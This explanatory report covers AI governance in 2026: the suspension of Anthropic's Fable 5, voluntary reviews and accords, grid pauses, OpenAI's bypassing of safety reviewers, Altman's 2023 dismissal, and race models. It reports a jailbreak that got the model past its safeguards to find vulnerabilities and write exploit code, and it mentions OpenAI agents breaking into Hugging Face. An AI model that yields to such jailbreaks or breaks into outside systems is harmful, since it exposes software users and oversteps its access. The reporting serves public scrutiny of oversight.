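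Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using either model. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

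The export controls caused the suspension, although Commerce had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged on, so the only way to comply at once was to switch off both models, Mythos and Fable, for everyone. Commerce let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable returned on 1 July.

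Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had set off the dispute by finding a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

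Anthropic's later tests support its claim that the danger was small. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that eight other models, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models so others could check, whereas the government's letter did not explain in any detail what the concern was. Still, officials had to decide quickly about a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and they could not know that the jailbreak would lead to nothing worse.

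### Was the order legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department doesn't have to publish a proposed rule or ask for comments first, so the requirement applies immediately. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein believes this was the first time any government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

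The letter cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China. It also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the first citation odd, because the order covered nearly all foreigners and the letter did not explain what military intelligence use the models enabled.

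The legal dispute is mainly about whether using a model online counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule fits a foreign employee who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It fits a foreign customer much less well, because the customer gets answers from the model without receiving the weights. Regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

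Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument is probably not enough, because the deemed export rule excludes object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), which can also be reverse-engineered with a lot of work.

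Another theory is that some of the answers are controlled technology, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon. That would make it easier to show that a foreigner had received something. It would also call for a narrower order, since most answers contain no such technology. The House evidently saw a gap in the law, because in January it passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology.

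Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which made a quick ruling on the main question much less likely. The department could therefore impose similar controls again, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users would have to comply before contesting them.

Anthropic made concessions before its model came back online. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless requests from programmers more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and compute. Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision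 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A request like this has no legal force, but it is harder to refuse when a competitor has just lost its best model for 18 days.

Anthropic objected to how Commerce used its power to block a model, not to the power itself, and wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write proper standards if Washington is going to switch models on and off. Without them, it is difficult to tell a safety decision from a political one. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth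 publicly celebrated the export order.

### Thirty days of voluntary review

The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June was ready in August. It lets developers give the government a model, as close to its finished form as possible, for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the White House showed the terms to leading companies but did not publish them. The review reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. The review appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

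During the review, the model reportedly sits in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it. This restriction could matter more than the 30 days because, if the report is right, it is one of the few public measures that limits internal deployment.

Larkfield, the imaginary developer with the $10 billion compute contract, planned to use its model internally for two months before release. If the government reviewed the model during the second month, Larkfield's staff would lose up to a month of internal use, but the release date would not move. If the review began after the two months were over, Larkfield would release the model a month later and pay another $150 million under its contract during that month. Larkfield could also decline the review, since the framework is voluntary.

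Secrecy weakens the review as a public check. If a developer releases a model after 30 days of testing, outsiders can't tell whether officials were satisfied, had objections that the developer ignored, or ran out of time. There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, because they could show attackers what a model can do, but it doesn't justify hiding which models qualify or what happens when officials object.

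### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
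- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that managers act on them

The accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies can choose their own auditors, and the accord doesn't require them to withhold a model that does badly in an audit.

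The companies met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The promise to hire an auditor is firmer than the September text because outsiders can check whether a company has done so by the end of the year, though it will be harder for them to find out what the auditor was allowed to see.

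The new board committee will have different effects at different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic already have board committees for safety. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can remove any director who serves on the new committee.

The accord has some use because it makes the six companies accept in public that outsiders should check their work, and a developer that later refuses an audit will have to explain why. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, but competition law could hinder this. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

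The accord suggests turning its commitments into law only "over time". Congress is considering a more demanding alternative, the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of advanced models under civilian control. A federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

### Grid connections and air permits

A large data centre can need as much electricity as a city. To get it from the grid, the developer or its landlord files a request, and engineers study whether the existing power lines and plants can supply it. The applicant puts down a deposit and may have to pay for new equipment. The site cannot draw power until the grid operator approves it, so a slow decision stops the project as effectively as a refusal.

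A company can avoid the wait by generating its own power on site, usually with gas turbines. These emit pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, so the company generally needs an air permit before it starts building. Under federal law, the regulator has up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major source of pollution. Companies sometimes dispute whether they need a permit, as xAI did over its turbines in Memphis.

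Both approvals come long before the rules on models apply. Larkfield's data centre needs power in month 24, but SB 53 may not require any disclosure about the model until its release in month 31.

Officials can delay many data centres at once by holding up their grid connections. On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. The audit had to be complete "before any data center project moves forward", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The same day, ERCOT paused approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. It also paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users.

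The requests were no longer a reliable guide to future demand, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. Developers of more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, were asking for a total of 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever had. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, already required users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes it as the regulatory foundation for the audit.

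ERCOT planned to audit up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The auditors wanted to know about each project's owners, tax breaks, water and power use, and plans to limit noise and traffic. None of their questions concerned what a developer would train in the building.

The pause had large gaps. It covered additional approvals, so data centres already running could keep operating. About 50 Texas counties, including the area around El Paso, are outside ERCOT's region. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) said that sites relying entirely on their own power were probably exempt too. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* advised developers in a hurry to consider options that did not need ERCOT's approval.

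On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres as well. If the halt included air permits, a company could no longer avoid the grid pause by applying to build its own gas plant. The regulator was issuing permits again by 16 November. The grid pause appears to have lasted longer. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due on 10 December.

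By then, ERCOT had cut the queue. In September it conditionally put 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in the top tier of Batch Zero and another 158 in a second tier. It excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts. Most large applicants had already put up $50,000 per megawatt to be in the study, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. That may discourage speculators, but it is a small sum for a developer with a $10 billion contract.

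A delay at this stage also costs a developer less than a delay to a finished model. If the grid operator held up Larkfield's data centre for four months, Larkfield would not yet owe its monthly payments, which start on delivery. The same delay after training would cost it $600 million in payments while it waited to release the model. The data centre's builder and its lenders would bear more of the cost of the earlier delay, though Larkfield would lose time unless it found compute in another state.

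### Can any authority refuse a training run in advance?

| Power | Spending on compute | Training | Internal deployment | Release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | None | Notice of runs above 10^25 operations | Little, if use is purely internal | Disclosure, evaluation, restriction, recall and fines |
| State AI laws | None | Disclosure of a safety framework | Disclosure of risks in California | Disclosure, with audits in Illinois |
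| US export controls | Consent for some chip sales abroad | Consent for some foreign staff to handle weights | Consent for some foreign staff | Consent for foreign users, on a disputed reading |
| Federal 30-day review | None | Optional early contact | Reported limits on staff use during review | Voluntary testing |
| White House Accord | None | Voluntary monitoring and audit | Voluntary monitoring and audit | Voluntary monitoring and audit |
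| Grid approvals and air permits | Consent before a site gets power or builds turbines | Indirect, if the run needs that site | Indirect | Indirect |

No authority in the EU or the United States has a general power to block a training run in advance because the model could be dangerous. The European Commission can learn that a large run is coming, but it can restrict the model only once it is on the market. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also focus on services for the public and exempt development that stays inside a company.

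A state can prevent a training run by denying power to the only data centre big enough for it. But the officials who decide would be assessing power and water use, and a developer with several sites could move the run. Export controls could keep foreign researchers away from a model during training, which would slow a company that depends on them, though it could continue with its American staff.

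If a state persuaded a court that a run was unlawful, the court could order the developer to stop it. California has asked a court to order changes at OpenAI, but only after an attack.

Even the main proposals for stronger government powers focus on model release. Shortly before the Fable 5 order, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside tests show to be unacceptably risky. Those tests need a trained model, so under his proposal the government would decide after the developer had paid for the training run.

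## How have reviewers been bypassed or replaced?

An overseer cannot refuse a release it hasn't heard about. It can do little if it gets false information or has only a few days to read the test results, and it can do nothing once someone has replaced its members. Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, but its record is not necessarily the worst in the industry. Outsiders know far more about OpenAI than about Google DeepMind or Meta because its directors fell out publicly with its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and because Altman and several former colleagues testified under oath in 2026 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk.

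There are five common ways round a reviewer who keeps the job.

| Route | Main case | Subject of the review | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not asking | GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Safety | Sworn testimony and Microsoft's confirmation |
| Misinforming | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Safety | Sworn testimony, which Altman disputes |
| Shortening | GPT-4o's tests, 2024 | Safety | Press report, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
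| Withholding resources | Superalignment team, 2023–2024 | Spending of compute on safety research | Press reports and a public statement by the team's co-leader |
| Reclassifying | xAI's gas turbines, 2024–2026 | Air pollution from powering compute | Aerial images, permits and regulators' decisions |

### Launching without asking

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the Deployment Safety Board, the joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft, had approved the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the episode in Musk's lawsuit. In 2024 Microsoft at first denied that its tests in India had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small test had included an early version and that the board had approved it only afterwards.

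Altman did not tell OpenAI's nonprofit directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. One director, Tasha McCauley, reportedly learned of it from an employee who took her aside after a board meeting. There is no sign that the test harmed anyone. But the panel had a right of consent, and approving the test afterward could not protect people who had already used the model.

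The launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is a weaker example. Helen Toner, another director at the time, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", according to Lopatto's live coverage of the trial. Part of the board did know, since Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were all directors. OpenAI also saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview. Directors who weren't told lost a chance to ask questions, but it is hard to call the launch a bypass when no published rule required the board to approve it.

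In a 2026 case, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, doubted that the company could pay for its future compute, and Altman left her out of some financial discussions, including a meeting with a major investor about buying servers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rift* (2026). Since August 2025 she had reported to Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, instead of to Altman (Fortune, 2026). Peers's *OpenAI’s Never-Ending Soap Opera* called this a demotion.

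These three accounts come from one story in The Information, so they do not confirm one another. Altman and Friar have denied any division over buying compute. There is also no evidence that Friar had the power to block a contract. Still, directors and investors depend on the finance chief for forecasts, and she cannot correct a colleague's optimistic figure in a meeting she doesn't attend.

### False reports of approval

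In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The other two were reportedly a feature that let customers adapt the model to particular tasks and one that turned it into a personal assistant.

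A dispute over GPT-4 Turbo followed in the autumn of 2023. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel's review. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's head of legal, who reportedly replied that he did not know where Altman had got that impression.

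Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, according to Piedmont Exedra. But Murati said she sent the model to the panel anyway, to be safe. If so, the review took place only because she had checked with the lawyers herself.

Altman denied in court that he had misled anyone in the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and OpenAI has played the episode down. Murati's testimony deserves considerable weight because she gave it under oath and Kwon's written reply supports it. It does not establish what Altman believed, since he could have misunderstood something Kwon told him earlier.

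Toner had made a broader complaint in 2024, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked, according to Fortune (2024). Falsely telling directors that a model passed its safety review can do more damage than telling them nothing, because it probably makes them less likely to ask about the review.

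### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Staff ran the framework's tests in one week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set, according to a Washington Post report that Sun Journal republished. Three unnamed people said that some safety staff felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, reports that testing took nine days.

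A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that the team had been able to complete them. Spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

In April, the preparedness team had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback plan was sensible because managers find it easier to accept a refusal if they still have something to launch. But the preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group, the employees who judge the results, that it would have limited time to analyse them.

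Shorter tests also bring in revenue sooner. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer with a $10 billion compute contract, tests its model for one week instead of a month, it starts earning money from the model about three weeks earlier. The contract does not penalise Larkfield for missing a danger that the longer test would have found.

In 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* reported that METR, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, wrote that it had "relatively little time" to test the company's o3 model. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising on safety.

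METR's statement is better evidence than the anonymous accounts, since METR put its name to a criticism of a company whose cooperation it needs. The number of days spent on testing is only a rough guide to how good the testing was, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. It would help to know which tests METR had to leave out.

### Compute for the Superalignment team

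In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to this. OpenAI's leaders reassessed compute budgets every quarter and routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between these reviews. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute.

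OpenAI never explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute when it made the promise and used 200 units over the following year.

| What the promise might mean | Units owed in the first year | Share of the 200 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 10% |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 2.5% |
| 20 units in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 0.5% to 1% |

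On these figures, a team that got 1% to 2% would have received far less than the promise most naturally implied, and somewhat less than if the compute had been spread evenly. OpenAI could still claim to be on schedule if it planned to deliver nearly everything in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team in the first year.

Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman replied by thanking him and calling for more safety work, but the passages Kahn quotes do not mention the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost its most influential advocate. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

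The Superalignment team was not an overseer, because it did research and could not refuse a release. Its shortage of compute still matters to overseers, who can hardly judge whether a very capable model is under control if nobody has worked out how to check. The case also concerns spending, because it involved dividing compute among teams, a kind of decision that outsiders almost never review. The executives who turned down the team's requests worked for the company that had made the promise, and the team had no independent body to appeal to.

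When OpenAI disbanded the team, it moved the roughly 25 remaining staff to other work. In October 2024 it did the same with its AGI Readiness team, according to Miles Brundage, who led it. Researchers can continue safety work after a change like this, but they no longer have a manager whose job is to argue for their budget.

### Temporary turbines and lesser models

xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the local grid could supply all the power it needed. It made up the difference with gas turbines on trailers. Aerial images from the spring of 2025 showed 35 turbines on the site, 33 of them apparently running. xAI had no air permit for any of them.

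xAI treated the turbines as temporary equipment, relying on an exemption that spared portable engines the usual permit if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. The Shelby County Health Department, the local regulator, accepted this at first. xAI maintained that it was complying with the law, while environmental groups argued that the exemption was never meant for what amounted to a power plant.

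The exemption let xAI run its turbines for about as long as it might otherwise have waited for a permit. In July 2025 the health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. By then xAI had used Colossus to train a new model, Grok 3.

xAI did much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a second set of turbines powered its expansion. Mississippi's regulator also accepted that temporary units needed no permit. Then, in January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule on gas turbines that undercut this argument, because it did not exempt large turbines merely for being portable. The rule was a general one and did not penalise xAI. In March a state board approved 41 permanent turbines in Southaven, and in April the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued over the ones already running there without permits.

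This case differs from the others because xAI did not mislead its reviewers. It offered a generous reading of a rule, and two regulators accepted it. The regulators were also judging pollution, not the safety of a model or the cost of a data centre. Still, xAI got its compute months before anyone had formally decided whether people living nearby should be exposed to the exhaust.

Developers can also reclassify models. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanied its major models, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable available). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had written in 2023 that it would prioritize safety testing of models more powerful than the industry's frontier, and that security researchers had concerns about GPT-4.1. It makes sense to spend more time testing the strongest models, but OpenAI both set the category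 and decided which of its models belonged in it.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was also about whether a rule applied, since OpenAI denied that its framework required safeguards against misalignment for that model. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented these safeguards for large-scale internal use. No independent body has ruled on either dispute.

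### Five days in November 2023

After OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the directors who had voted to remove him were replaced. Before the dismissal, the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. That autumn, Sutskever sent Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo about 70 pages of messages and other documents. He accused Altman of misleading executives and directors, including about safety procedures. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

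On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman, and Sutskever told him on a video call. The directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned from OpenAI the same day. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the plan moments before the announcement.

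OpenAI was also about to close a deal with the investment firm Thrive Capital that valued the company at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares. Thrive put the deal on hold within hours of Altman's dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned.

Investors and executives pressed the directors on Saturday 18 November to reverse Altman's dismissal. Altman testified in 2026 that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to Daily Journal. They began to discuss his return, but he wanted the directors who had dismissed him to leave the board, and they did not agree.

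By the evening of Sunday 19 November the talks had failed. The directors replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, which their colleagues could join. Fortune (2026) reported that Murati replied "Sam this is very bad" when Altman texted her during these days to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction.

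On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he "deeply regretted" his part in the dismissal.

Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, joined as chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined as a member. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he agreed to an outside review.

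Altman also had a say in who would oversee that review. During the negotiations, he texted Nadella to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor in charge of the investigation. The departing directors had wanted an independent board to supervise it.

### Why the power to dismiss Altman failed

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman and the votes to do it. According to California Insider, Altman later said of this right that "in practice it didn't quite work" and called this "its own kind of governance failure".

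A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it cannot make staff stay or investors provide money. OpenAI's main assets were people who knew how to build its models and access to a huge amount of compute, most of which came from Microsoft. Microsoft also had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. By hiring Altman and his colleagues, as it offered to do, it could have rebuilt a large part of OpenAI in-house, where the nonprofit's directors would have had no say.

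On Friday evening, an employee who hoped to sell $1 million of shares in the Thrive deal would have risked both her salary and her shares by threatening to resign. By Monday, Microsoft's offer had removed the risk to her salary. Her shares would be worth little if most of her colleagues left, whether or not she joined them, and $1 million if Altman came back. Signing the letter was therefore the safe choice, even if she thought the directors had a point. Each signature made a mass departure more likely, which gave the next person a stronger reason to sign.

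So 700 signatures do not prove that 700 people thought Altman had been honest. Some employees were certainly loyal to him, and others resented directors who would not explain themselves. Some who hesitated reportedly got pleading calls and messages from colleagues.

The directors could have held out, but they might have been left controlling a company with almost no staff while Microsoft built the same models without them. Directors who cared about safety had little reason to prefer that outcome. Sutskever said in a deposition that he believed OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

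The directors may have given in to a bluff. Microsoft would have had to hire hundreds of people at once and find a way to compensate them for their shares, and it probably preferred to keep its existing arrangement with OpenAI. Nobody had to test the threat, because the directors reached an agreement in less than five days.

The directors made their position worse by following legal advice to say little. All weekend, employees and investors heard Altman's side from his allies and almost nothing from the board. A fuller explanation might have won over some of the staff, but it would not have led Thrive to release its money or Microsoft to withdraw its job offers.

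### The outside review

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review, and OpenAI announced the result in March 2024. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct did not require them to remove him. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman then rejoined the board.

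OpenAI published a roughly 800-word summary of WilmerHale's inquiry. The firm reportedly wrote no full report and gave its findings orally to Taylor and Summers. Several people close to the inquiry complained that it was too narrow and that investigators did not initially contact some important witnesses. Taylor called the inquiry thorough and independent. Without a written report, outsiders cannot compare WilmerHale's evidence with Sutskever's documents.

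OpenAI cited the review in 2024 to answer Toner's complaint about inaccurate safety information, but the finding does not really contradict her. The directors could have dismissed Altman without believing that a particular model was dangerous. If they could not trust what he told them, they might have concluded that they would never know whether a model was dangerous. This makes November 2023 a dispute about safety oversight, even if no unsafe product caused it. By either account, the dispute was not about spending.

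### The evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business. Among other things, he asked the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and remove both men from their posts. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a rival.

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, as Fortune (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, 18 May, and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS.

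OpenAI won the case because of a time limit, so the jury did not decide whether it had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

Until the trial, much of the case against Altman had rested on anonymous sources, memos that few people had seen and Toner's interviews. At the trial, Toner, McCauley and Murati described similar behaviour under oath. Murati's concern was that Altman told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Toner said that no single act had led to the dismissal, which helps to explain why the directors found it hard to justify in a short statement.

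These witnesses were not neutral. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats, and Murati had given Sutskever material for his documents and later founded a competing company. But Murati had also signed the letter demanding Altman's return, because she thought OpenAI would fall apart without him. Her criticism is more believable because she made it while accepting that the company depended on him.

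Altman said under oath that he doubted a lack of candour was the directors' full reason for dismissing him, and pointed out that they had asked him back the next day. That shows how quickly their resolve weakened, but it is poor evidence that they had invented their reason, because investors and executives were already putting pressure on them by Saturday, and on Sunday they appointed someone else.

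The directors who dismissed Altman were not rejecting a particular model or compute contract, and there is no sign that one was pending before them. The consequences for scaling came in 2025, when Altman signed OpenAI's huge compute deals with the support of a board that Taylor chaired.

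## Why does competition lead developers to weaken their own rules?

A company may lose money by delaying a model if its competitors don't wait too, even if everyone who reviews the model agrees that a delay would make it safer. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, and one rival each have a 50% chance of being first to a market worth $100 billion to whichever gets there first. Larkfield's safety committee asks for a few months of extra work, which would cut Larkfield's chance to 40%. The delay would cost Larkfield an expected $10 billion, which is ten percentage points of $100 billion.

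The extra work would also lower the risk of a serious accident by two percentage points. An accident would cost Larkfield $200 billion and society $2 trillion, so the lower risk is worth $4 billion to the company and $40 billion to society. Larkfield is $6 billion better off if it overrides the committee, but society would be at least $30 billion better off if Larkfield waited, and probably more, because the rival would gain much of what Larkfield lost.

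The committee can still win some arguments, because Larkfield would wait if the work lowered the accident risk by more than five points or if waiting cut its chance of winning by less than four.

The rival faces the same choice. The table shows how much better or worse off Larkfield is than if neither company waited, assuming each company counts only the cost of its own accidents.

| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
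| --- | --- | --- |
| Larkfield waits | $4bn gain | $6bn loss |
| Larkfield goes ahead | $10bn gain | No change |

Larkfield and its rival are each $6 billion better off going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead. Yet each would gain $4 billion if both waited the same length of time, because they would avoid the $10 billion cost and each would still have a 50% chance of winning.

Managers who expect to face this choice at every release have a reason to change the rule in advance. Rewriting a policy when no model is awaiting approval attracts less attention than overruling a committee that has just rejected one.

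### What a simple model of the race predicts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

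A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a success is worth to the losers depends on "enmity", which measures how much the teams mind losing. At an enmity of 1, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while at 0 they don't care who wins. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given the others' choices.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the same amount, however many rivals it has. But the cut adds to the risk of disaster only if that team wins, which is less likely when it has more rivals. Teams therefore become less careful as the number of teams grows. Their safety level settles at µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where µ is the range of ability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams.

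Applying the paper's formulas to an ability range of 2 and an enmity of 1 gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity would cut the 60% in the top row to 20%.

Surprisingly, information about rivals can make teams less careful. When teams know everyone's ability, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of the next team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close its rival is has less reason to cut its precautions so far.

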